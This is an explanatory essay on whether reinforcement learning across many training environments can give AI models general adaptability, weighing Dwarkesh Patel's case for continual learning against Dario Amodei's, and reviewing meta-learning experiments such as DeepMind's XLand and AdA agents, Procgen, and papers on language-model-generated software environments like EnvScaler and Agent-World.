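# Can reinforcement learning across many environments produce general adaptability, and what must be learned on the job?

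## The bet on many training environments and the objection to it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous body of writing. During reinforcement learning (RL), which comes afterwards, the model acts and receives a score, and the training procedure changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Much of this training takes place in environments, which are task settings with a starting state, permitted actions, consequences and a way of scoring the result. An environment might be a code repository with a bug in it, or a working copy of a shopping website.

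The companies hope that training a model in enough different environments will let it handle work it wasn't trained on. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, objected to this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (26 June 2026). He asked what environment could make an AI as good at politics as President Lyndon Johnson. He thinks this kind of skill comes from acting in the world and learning from what happens.

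### How a model learns in an environment

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training sets and that normally stay fixed after release. The weights start out random, and pretraining adjusts them as the model predicts trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports using 45 trillion. After pretraining, a model can describe how programmers fix bugs, but training has not yet rewarded it for fixing one.

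*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built bug-fixing environments from reported faults and their repairs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An automated agent set up each project so that its tests would run. DeepSeek kept a case only if the human repair made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail, which is good evidence that the tests detect the fault. The company trained on 24,667 coding tasks.

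In training, the model gets the fault report and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Many copies of it attempt the repair in parallel, each in its own identical copy of the repository, and a program then runs the tests on every result. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes the same loop: draw a problem, run a group of attempts, score them, update the weights. The update depends on how each attempt did relative to its group. If attempt *i* scores *rᵢ* and the group's average is *m*, its "advantage" is *rᵢ − m*. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and score 1, while six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25, so a passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and a failing one of −0.25. The update makes the steps of the passing attempts more probable and those of the failing attempts less probable, in proportion. (Cursor's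 actual scores also take in coding style, length and so on.)

If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and several said that a useful task is one the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. So this kind of RL needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, and a great many attempts from the same starting point. Some researchers go further and argue that RL only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already reach. Cursor's results count against that, at least for coding. On tasks kept out of training, both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose as training went on.

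Researchers call RL on tasks whose results a program can check "RL with verifiable rewards" (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. In that paper, the model receives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero for anything else. Mathematics and code came first because they are easy to check. Companies have since added spreadsheets, customer databases and clones of office software. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and the news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model's training after pretraining involved "no algorithmic innovation" and that all the substantive changes were in the pipelines that produce data, tasks and environments.

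### Why breadth might produce adaptability

The optimistic argument is that varied tasks teach a model general habits. A model that practises one kind of task can score well with tricks that work only there. When the tasks differ in most of their details, the habits that still help are general ones, such as exploring before acting, checking the work, and recovering from an error instead of building on it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company, Mechanize, builds training environments, made this argument in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They called the RL of the day brittle outside its training tasks and predicted that thousands of diverse environments would fix this, giving models "capable of quickly adapting to entirely new tasks".

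Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the further claim that the habits carry over to new tasks in his interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). He compared RL with pretraining. As he remembered it, OpenAI trained GPT-1, an early language model, on a narrow body of literary text, probably fan fiction, and it generalised poorly to other writing. In his account, GPT-2 did generalise, because it was trained on a broad scrape of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a rough linear regression on numbers it had never seen. Amodei thinks RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code to many other tasks. He said RL is not meant to teach every skill, just as pretraining was not meant to show the model every possible sentence.

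The analogy is suggestive, but breadth is harder to achieve in RL because somebody has to build each environment, whereas the text for GPT-2 already existed. Barnett and colleagues estimated that the 600,000 mathematics problems behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, amount to about six years of human work, and that RL on the scale of pretraining would need roughly 10,000 years' worth. They proposed reaching that scale by having models rebuild existing software from specifications. The web also contains writing about nearly everything people do, including elections, while environments sample only what can run inside a data centre. GPT-2 is evidence that a model generalises across the range its training samples, but weaker evidence that it generalises beyond that range.

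The early results fit this reading. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that RL on coding tasks also improved a model's mathematics, general reasoning and use of other tools. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports gains on tool-use tests with environments and tools that were not in its RL training. Training can therefore improve performance on tasks somewhat different from the training tasks. But all of these tests are short computer tasks with checkable answers.

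In the last step of the argument, a model learns the job through in-context learning, which means it improves within a session by using information in its working text, while its weights stay unchanged. A new employee may need six months to become useful. If a model can hold six months of experience in its working text and learn from it, nobody needs to retrain it for the job. Amodei said a million tokens can already amount to days of human learning, and described in-context learning as something like human learning on the job, only weaker and shorter-lived. Patel suggested that coding is a special case because the code itself serves as an outside memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that coding was an example of his point, because a programmer may expect to take six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its working text and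 learns what it needs there.

### Patel's objection and how it developed

In a June essay, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours on language-model tools for tidying transcripts and choosing clips from his interviews. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, but it bothered him more that they didn't improve. His human editors had improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. A model would start to pick up his taste in the middle of a session, then lose all of it at the end. He compared writing better instructions for the next session to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument.

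The missing ability is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release, whether stored in notes, the weights or both. Patel uses the term more narrowly, for changes to the weights, and gives the example of learning the saxophone to explain why. The example is well chosen, but it favours his case because playing an instrument depends on trained muscles and a trained ear, while much office work is closer to language.

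Several readers replied that Patel had mistaken a difference of degree for one of kind. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that people on the job do something much like RL when they notice that something went well or badly and adjust. He said AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but that both weaknesses were already shrinking. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called it a systems problem. He argued that nobody had yet given a model the full record of their working life in a form it could use, and that once somebody did, the result would look indistinguishable from continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought better tools would already have fixed much of Patel's problem.

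Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build skills into models beforehand, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He argued that this is pointless if AI models will soon learn on the job as people do, because people don't rehearse every program they might one day use, and that human-level AI is not close if the models won't learn this way. He gave the example of a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told him that one could easily train a model for that. Patel answered that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training loop for each such task in each laboratory, with its own way of preparing slides.

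The dilemma is a weaker argument than the story because it treats the environments as a substitute for a general learner, whereas Amodei sees them as the way to make one. He gave the GPT-2 comparison when Patel pressed him on this point. Patel also conceded that it makes sense to build in common skills once, for all copies of a model, even if each copy could learn them on its own. Barber and Denain found fast growth in environments for office work, but that doesn't settle the question, because a company would buy those whether it hoped for generalisation or only for a product that handles expense reports.

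Two more essays in June 2026 supplied the mechanism that the earlier ones lacked. The first, Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, was about sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model, and called the gap "close to a million fold". Using DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, the gap would be 225,000-fold, which barely weakens his argument. Patel acknowledged that this inefficiency may not matter for common tasks, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

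Patel's essay of 26 June mainly argues that models learn very little from each attempt, which matters where experience is scarce. For this reason, he argued, a checkable result is not enough. A domain must also be "grindable", his word for one in which the same situation can be replayed thousands of times in parallel. A bug in a repository can be replayed this way, but nobody can rerun an election, a lawsuit or a new business with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered. The results may also take months or years to arrive.

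He then argued that the most useful information becomes available only once a model is in use, such as how a particular organisation works, what its staff want from the model and which mistakes the model makes there. By his estimate, the companies use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, and the models learn almost nothing from it. Even a model that became expert during one session would lose that expertise afterwards unless its weights were updated to include it.

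Patel thought that a longer session would need too much memory. He put the working memory of Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, at 320 kilobytes per token. This part of his case quickly became outdated. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, three months after he made it, gives 890 bytes per token for the main part of that memory, more than 350 times less. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that Patel had once suggested to Amodei as the upper figure for six months on the job would fit in about 89 gigabytes. However, the DeepSeek model accepts only a million tokens, and drawing the right lesson from a long record is harder than storing it.

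This shows that nobody can train a model on Texas politics the way Cursor trains one on code, but not that general habits fail to transfer. The optimists never planned to do that training, because they expect a model trained elsewhere to learn quickly once it is working in Texas. Patel recognised this. He wrote that how well RLVR generalises is "an open empirical question", and that spending a trillion dollars on environments might give a different answer from the billions spent so far. His one piece of evidence for pessimism was a remark by Amodei that models may do worse on long inputs if they trained on short ones. He inferred from this that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones, though he added that he might be reading too much into it. He probably was, because Amodei was explaining an engineering problem with long inputs rather than reporting a finding about judgement.

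### Three meanings of "training data alone"

People who ask whether an AI could match Johnson from training data alone may have quite different kinds of data in mind, and Patel's objection is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

The objection is strong against training on recorded text. Skilled people rely on tacit knowledge, which they have not put into words, or cannot, and reading about a skill gives no practice in it. But hardly anyone in the dispute relies on text alone. The companies turned to RL because training on text had not made models reliable workers.

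The labs are betting on simulated experience, and the strength of the objection to it depends on the domain. Software in a container behaves as it does anywhere else, so a model that practises on it is practising the real task. A simulated senator behaves according to its designers' assumptions, or another language model's predictions, about senators. If these are wrong, more practice makes the model better at the wrong task. This limits what a model can learn about senators from one simulator, but a model that has practised in many simulators, each wrong in a different way, might still be quicker to detect how a real senator differs.

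The widest meaning covers everything a company gathers before release. This can include demonstrations by experts, interviews with practitioners and records of earlier models at work. Barber and Denain note that Cursor can build training tasks from its users' data. The objection is weakest against this meaning, because if deployment reveals the valuable facts, a company can collect them and train the next model on them. Patel himself expected diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a great deal on the job and the millionth seldom seeing anything new. No company can gather in advance facts that do not exist yet or that are specific to one place, such as who fell out with whom at a client's office last week. A model has to learn such facts on the job, but they fit easily into the text it works from during a session or into a page of notes. The hard cases are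 those in which months in one place have produced a feel for it that no page of notes would convey.

### What each side predicts

Both sides have given dates, though few of them say how anyone would measure the outcome.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2028 that AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person |
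| Lambert, in Interconnects | 2025 | In-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation, around 2027 |
| Patel | December 2025 | An early form of continual learning in 2026; human level perhaps 5 to 10 years later |
| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | About even odds, within one to three years, of an AI as good as a video editor with six months on the job |
| Amodei, to Patel | February 2026 | A "good chance" that a single model learns on the job within one to two years |
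| Patel | June 2026 | More demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 |

Amodei gave 90 per cent odds that within ten years AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center". Most of his remaining technical doubt concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Barnett and colleagues were more cautious. They doubted that their own method would lead to full automation, since even a sophisticated coder may be a poor manager.

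In his picture of the end of 2027, Patel concedes more to the optimists than his question about Johnson suggests. He imagines an AI that works beside a person for a full week. The person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and after a thumbs up the underlying model absorbs what the AI learned. Each round extends its skill to related work, until experience after release matters more than training before it. RLVR is necessary in this picture because it produces an agent worth deploying, one that can get started on an unfamiliar problem and try another approach when one fails. Patel thus expects a good deal of what RLVR teaches to transfer, enough to make the agent a competent beginner.

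If Amodei is right, a model with fixed weights should keep improving through a long assignment until it does as well as an experienced person, even in a field where nobody could build a training environment. Patel's view implies instead that the model would level off well short of that, and that passing notes from one session to the next would not close the gap. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel used the saxophone example again to argue that notes are not enough and that at some stage the experience has to go into the brain.

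## XLand: agents that learned to adapt across billions of simulated tasks

A network can learn without changing its weights if it has a memory and its training rewarded it for using that memory well. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried this on a large scale in simulated worlds. By 2023 its researchers had trained an agent that worked out the hidden rules of unfamiliar games within minutes, about as quickly as people did. The agent knew no language and was tiny by today's standards, but it is still an unusually clean test of whether varied RL can produce adaptation, because the researchers controlled everything it had ever experienced.

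### How training can produce a learner

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) proposed much the same way of doing this with RL, in the same month. Both used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, and gave it its previous action and the reward that followed as extra inputs. An ordinary RL algorithm adjusted the network's weights slowly over thousands of tasks. Within a single task, the network could store what it had found out only in its internal state.

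Suppose the agent gets *k* attempts at each task and earns a total reward of *Rᵢ* on attempt *i*. Training looks for the weights *θ* that maximise

*J(θ)* = E[*R₁* + *R₂* + … + *Rₖ*],

where E is the average over tasks drawn at random from some collection, and over chance events within them. The agent's memory carries over from each attempt to the next and goes blank only when a new task begins. An attempt that earns nothing can therefore be worthwhile, if what the agent finds out raises its reward later.

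An agent can benefit from exploring when it can't see which action is best. Suppose an episode consists of ten pulls on two levers. One lever gives a reward of 1 every time and the other gives nothing, and the rewarding lever varies at random between episodes. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets 10 in half the episodes and 0 in the other half, for an average of 5. An agent that tries the left lever once, then stays if it got a reward and switches if it didn't, gets either 10 or 9, for an average of 9.5. Training therefore favours trying a lever before committing to one, which a network can do only if it remembers the result of the first pull.

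Suppose the left lever gives the reward with probability *q*. Always pulling left earns 10*q* on average, while trying left first and switching if it fails earns 10*q* + 9(1 − *q*), an extra 9(1 − *q*). That advantage is 4.5 at *q* = 0.5, 0.09 at *q* = 0.99, and zero if the left lever always gives the reward. In that last case, training doesn't reward checking, so the agent wouldn't have learned to switch if someone later swapped the levers. Training rewards adaptation only when tasks often differ in hidden ways that require different actions.

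Wang and colleagues ran a harder version in which each of two levers gave a reward with its own hidden probability and the agent had 100 pulls. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the network's weights and tested it on new pairs of levers. It lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms for these problems, though more than the optimal method. When they stopped giving the network its rewards as an input, it did no better than chance. In another of their tasks, the agent had eleven levers and five pulls. One lever gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but its exact reward revealed which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the informative lever first, giving up immediate reward, and then to use its other four pulls on the lever that gave 5.

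However, the learned procedure is suited to the tasks it was trained on. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of levers whose chances of reward always added up to one, so pulling either lever gave information about both. These networks did better on linked levers than the network trained on independent levers, but worse on independent levers, because they relied on a link that was no longer there. Even with two levers, training taught the networks an assumption about how tasks work along with a method of learning.

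### XLand: new games without practice

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional game world in which a program generates each task. The program lays out floors and ramps, scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs over them, and adds other players, many of them earlier agents. It gives each player a goal, such as holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or staying out of an opponent's sight. The team estimated that there are more than 10¹⁶ possible landscapes on a nine-by-nine grid and more than 10³⁷ two-player games. The agent sees the world in the first person, receives its own goal in coded form, and has two minutes for each task.

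Most tasks drawn at random from such a space are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from, just as an agent learns nothing from a coding problem when every attempt fails. The team's software therefore tested each task before using it, with ten runs by the agent and ten by a player that moved at random. It kept a task only if the agent reliably beat the random player, the random player did badly, and the agent seldom scored high. As the agent improved, harder tasks and stronger opponents passed the filter. When the researchers removed the filter, the agent's performance on games near the bottom of its range fell by about 65 per cent.

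The final agent earned some reward on 95 per cent of the held-out test tasks, and the team found that the rest were impossible for people too. This is a low bar, since an agent can earn some reward by being in the right position for a single moment. The 42 hand-written tasks are more revealing, because the generator would have produced some of them rarely or never. In one, the agent had to reach an upper floor that had no ramp leading to it, a layout that could not occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might have been looking for a ramp under the objects, or might simply move things around when it has found no better option. Under either explanation, behaviour learned in training helped the agent in a kind of world it had never trained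 in.

The agent failed other hand-written tasks. No landscape in training contained a pit without a way out, and when the researchers put a chasm between the agent and its goal, it fell in and stayed there. They concluded that "agents assume that they cannot get trapped". The agent also failed when it had to lead another player to a certain floor. The other player was following it, so walking there might have been enough, but the agent never experimented to find out how the other player behaved.

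This agent did not receive its reward as an input, so its performance is evidence of transfer but provides little evidence about learning from results. To improve the agent on a particular hand-written task, the team resumed updating its weights, training it on that task for another 100 million steps. This took half an hour of computing and raised the reward by 340 per cent on average. At the game's normal speed, 100 million steps are about five months of continuous play.

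### Adaptive Agent: practice within a session

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, aimed to get such improvement from a few minutes of play, without changing the agent's weights. They added hidden rules to XLand. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and be replaced by a purple cube. The agent may see the whole rule, part of it, or only that some rule exists, and combining the wrong pair can destroy an object it needs. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. This is the lever problem in a richer setting. The rules vary from task to task, and the agent has to experiment to discover whatever it isn't shown.

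Adaptation depended heavily on the agent's memory. A plain recurrent network, which must compress its whole past into one internal state, failed to adapt in these worlds. The team's agent, AdA, used a Transformer-XL, a network that stores its activity from earlier steps and can retrieve whatever is relevant to the current one. Giving the recurrent network a similar ability removed most of the difference in performance.

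The researchers also improved how they chose training tasks. Their best method kept an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to fall furthest short of what was achievable, and replaced a task when it found a more promising one. They measured the shortfall only on the last attempt, so the archive favoured tasks that the agent still hadn't mastered after practice. Agents trained this way did far better than agents given random tasks. Large models also needed help early in training. A model with 265 million parameters in its main network did worse than one with 23 million when both were trained from scratch, but clearly better when it spent the first four billion steps partly imitating a small model.

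Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks, and it improved with more attempts on over 80 per cent of them. Its score rose most between one attempt and two, and kept rising up to 13 attempts, although training had never allowed more than six. In a task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent spent its first attempts trying different combinations of objects, sometimes reaching a dead end. Once it had found the right combination, it fetched those objects more directly each time. After eight attempts, AdA scored nearly as well as a version whose weights the team had trained further on the test tasks.

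The team compared AdA with human players on 30 hand-written tasks. Median scores rose at similar rates for both, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the players did. The comparison is better evidence about speed of improvement than about skill, because the players complained of lag and the team allowed for this by rescaling each side's scores by its own best result. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, and AdA solved some that people could not, probably because the players found the controls too fiddly.

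AdA learned to adapt quickly by training for 100 billion steps, or roughly 420 years of play at the game's normal speed. Patel's complaint about sample efficiency therefore applies fully to the training but hardly at all to the trained agent. As he acknowledged, a company pays for training only once.

The team then varied one thing at a time, with a single training run for each setting.

| What changed | Range | What happened |
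|---|---|---|
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million to 25 billion | Higher scores, above all on the agent's weaker tasks; the larger model gained more |
| Model size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, with a bigger benefit when the agent had more attempts |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when every attempt already fitted in the shorter memory |
| Most attempts per task in training | 6 or 24 | With 6, improvement stopped after 13 attempts; with 24, it continued in sessions of over half an hour |

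The 25 billion tasks were less varied than that number suggests, because they were combinations of 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games. The smaller pool combined 4,000 landscapes with 50,000 games. The complexity of the tasks mattered as well as their number, since making the model bigger helped less when the tasks were too simple.

The result on attempts supports Patel's suspicion that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones, and it is better evidence than Amodei's remark. Agents that had trained on at most six attempts stopped improving after about twice that number, and a longer memory didn't help because they had never learned to use it. Training on longer series of attempts solved the problem. This was practical in XLand because even the long series lasted minutes, but it would be much harder for a job that takes six months to learn.

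Later work has mostly tried to make such agents more flexible and reduce the computing they need. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, still treat AdA as the culmination of this line of research. They describe AMAGO, an agent that needs only a new input module when it moves to a different kind of environment, and hierarchical transformers, which need less computing because they compare whole attempts with one another. They also complain that research groups use different benchmarks and measures, which makes it hard to tell whose agent adapts best. In their view, there is still little work in this field on generating better environments, though companies now build many of them for language models.

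### How much variety is enough

AdA did better with its largest pool of training tasks than with a smaller one, but both were enormous, so the comparison doesn't show how many tasks an agent needs before it starts to adapt. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) tested smaller numbers in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with program-generated levels, and trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game before testing them on new ones. Agents trained on few levels did well on those levels but much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels of a single game.

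Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a problem simple enough that a network can be compared with the best possible strategies. It involves no actions or rewards, only in-context learning. Each task has a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The network sees at most 16 examples per task, each with an input *x*, also eight numbers, and an answer *y* = *w*·*x* + noise, and has to predict the next answer. The researchers trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on a fixed set of *M* tasks and then tested them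 on tasks with a new *w*.

A network can approach this by recognition or by calculation. Recognition means working out which of the *M* training tasks best explains the examples so far, and predicting from a weighted average of the likely ones. No strategy does better on the training tasks, but it fails when the new *w* is far from all of them. Calculation means estimating *w* afresh by a standard method called ridge regression,

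*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where *X* holds the inputs seen so far, *y* now stands for all their answers, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *I* is the identity matrix. This works for any *w*.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network relied on recognition and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it moved gradually towards calculation. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of the same tasks pushed the network back towards recognition, but above it, more examples pushed the network further towards calculation, even though recognition would have given it a better score in training. Extra data without extra variety can therefore make a model better or worse at new tasks, depending on how varied its training tasks already are.

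The threshold depended on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of *w*, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, whereas the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length. Making a small network bigger also raised the threshold. This agrees with AdA, whose larger models lost more from a small pool, but Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks coped better with new levels. None of these numbers carries over to other kinds of task. DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks happen to fall between 16,384 and 32,768, but nobody knows how many dimensions programming has.

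### New tasks and new kinds of task

In all these experiments, the main tests used new tasks from the same generator as the training tasks. The program that produced AdA's training tasks also produced its 1,000 test tasks. Procgen's new levels came from the games on which the agents had trained, and Raventós and colleagues drew each new *w* from the same bell curve as the old ones. Such tests are worth passing, as the failures in Procgen show, but they measure adaptation within a family of tasks. A person who starts a job in an unfamiliar trade faces a new kind of task, for which no generator exists.

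DeepMind's hand-written tasks come closest to that situation. The agents often succeeded when a task combined familiar parts in a new way, as capture the flag did for the 2021 agent. They tended to fail when a task broke a regularity that had held throughout training, as the inescapable chasm did. AdA similarly failed a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand. Even the strangest hand-written task kept XLand's physics, controls, objects and way of stating goals, whereas a new job may change all of those at once.

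However, AdA could also learn from demonstrations, which its training had never included. In one experiment, Bauer and colleagues let an expert agent play the first attempt while AdA received what the expert saw. AdA then did better on its own attempts than it did without the demonstration. Human demonstrations also worked remarkably well on some tasks, but they did not overcome the limits of the tasks on which AdA had trained.

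Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 suggests getting around this problem by widening the training until the family of tasks includes the real world. The slow growth of the threshold in the regression experiment is encouraging for this plan, but the training tasks there were a fair sample of the whole family. Environments for language models are not, and adding more tasks of the same sort would not fill the gaps. An agent could then, like Wang's networks with the linked levers, become expert at learning in one kind of world and, as a result, do worse in another.

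The XLand experiments also didn't test whether a model can keep what it learns or handle long waits for results, which are serious omissions for the kind of work Patel has in mind. AdA's memory was reset before each new task, so it started its thousandth test task with no more experience than its first. It never had to wait long for results, because no attempt lasted more than 40 seconds.

Language models do not start from nothing, which gives the optimists a better argument than the number of tasks does. AdA began with random weights and, apart from the help of its small teacher, learned everything it knew from XLand. The 2021 agent had never met a pit that could trap it and had no other way to learn about one, whereas a language model has read about many. If pretraining supplies the knowledge of how the world differs from the training environments, RL may need to add only the habits of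 exploring, checking and changing course. Experiments with agents that cannot read do not test that idea.

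## Training language-model agents in many software environments

Researchers have started to test transfer in language-model agents by having language models write small software applications for other models to practise in. A team in China generated almost two thousand of these applications and measured how a model's scores on other software changed as the number of practice applications grew.

### How language models build environments

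If a model learned hotel booking by practising on a real booking service, thousands of simultaneous attempts would make thousands of real bookings. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that real services are costly to use at this scale and that network delays make RL unstable. Another language model could simulate the service, but it might invent or forget a booking. Several teams therefore have a language model write the service as an ordinary program, which behaves consistently and can be reset instantly.

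*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process most clearly. For a hotel-booking system, a language model would plan what the database has to record and which rules apply, then write a function, called a tool, for each action, such as listing free rooms or cancelling a booking. One model then makes 100 calls to these tools, some deliberately wrong, while another reads the code and judges whether each response was right. The team discarded any environment that scored below 85 per cent. Next, a model fills the database with records, so that the agent has bookings to cancel, for example, and writes tasks to match.

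The last part is the checker. A model breaks each task into conditions that should hold at the end and writes a short test for each. If the task is to move a guest to the cheapest free room, one test might look for a booking in that room and another might confirm that the old booking has gone. With *K* tests, the reward is

*r* = (*c₁*(*S*) + *c₂*(*S*) + … + *c_K*(*S*)) / *K*,

where *S* is the final state of the database and each *c* is 1 if its test passes and 0 if it fails. An agent that passes three tests out of four scores 0.75, whatever route it took. Xu and colleagues found that the final state was not enough. Their reward also compares the agent's tool calls with a reference solution, and training worked best when the two parts had equal weight. One likely reason is that a task that only asks for information leaves the database unchanged.

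Song and colleagues spent about $1 on each of their 191 environments and 6 cents on each task, whereas Barber and Denain's interviewees usually paid $200 to $2,000 per task. The cheap environments are cruder. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the way a model represents a business may differ from how a real one works, and that their environments leave out slow responses and network faults.

### Agent-World: from 0 to 1,978 environments

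Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, relied more on real-world sources. They took themes from product documents, descriptions of existing tools, and the specifications of public servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. An agent then searched the web for data to fill each database. This produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

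The team wrote many of the tasks by starting from the solution. Software picked a chain of tools at random, favouring pairs in which one tool needs the other's output, and ran the chain to get an answer. A language model then wrote a request that would require those steps, without naming the tools. For tasks with loops and conditions, a model wrote the request first and then a program to solve it. An agent attempted every task five times, and the team kept those it solved at least twice. Even so, Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro, a strong model from ByteDance, succeeded in only one of ten attempts on most of the tasks it tried. The team took this as a sign that the tasks were hard, though vague requests or faulty checkers would produce the same pattern.

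In the main experiment, the team trained versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, in 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and tested them in four domains from outside benchmarks.

| Test domain | What the model has to do | Untrained | 1,978 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark, Postgres | Work with a database | 4.8% | 19.9% |
| BFCL, web search | Answer questions by searching the web | 7.0% | 47.0% |
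| BFCL, multi-turn | Carry out a series of requests with tools | 35.4% | 44.5% |
| τ²-Bench, airline | Serve an airline's customers | 26.5% | 40.0% |
| Reported average | | 18.4% | 38.5% |

(The last two scores in the right-hand column come from the paper's main results, which is probably why the four average 37.9 instead of 38.5.)

Scores rose most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that. Web search alone accounts for half of the rise in the average. The choice of domains also affects the average, because the full results are more mixed. On τ²-Bench's retail tasks, the model went from 34.0 to 72.8 per cent, a bigger gain than on the airline tasks. On MCP-Mark's browser tasks, it scored 4.0 per cent both before and after training. On one set of simple tool calls, it fell from 90.2 to 83.3 per cent. On MCP-Mark as a whole, the 8B model scored 8.9 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2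 scored 53.1, although the paper's abstract says that its models beat strong proprietary ones.

Before RL, the team trained the model to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by a stronger model, so the improvement from 18.4 per cent reflects both kinds of training. Song and colleagues measured the two separately. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, imitation raised Qwen3-8B from 28.9 to 37.0 per cent, and RL then raised it to 41.9. RL without imitation reached 37.6. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, RL alone raised the same model's multi-turn score by three points but lowered its τ²-Bench score by about three. Generated environments are useful for RL, but a good part of the gain comes from imitating a more capable model.

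Dong and colleagues also tried aiming the training at a model's weaknesses. An automated agent studied the model's failures on new tasks, identified the environments where the model did worst, and wrote guidelines for generating more tasks of the kind the model got wrong. Two rounds of this training raised a 14B model's score on the Postgres tasks from 29.5 to 38.1 per cent, with most of the gain in the first round. A company can use this method to repair a known weakness before release if it can build an environment in which the weakness appears.

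### How different the tests were

The three projects report similar improvements from very different numbers of environments.

| Project | Environments | Qwen3-8B on BFCL multi-turn, before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EnvFactory* | 85 | 41.3% → 49.0% | 7.8 |
| *EnvScaler* | 191 | 28.9% → 41.9% | 13.0 |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | 35.4% → 44.5% | 9.1 |

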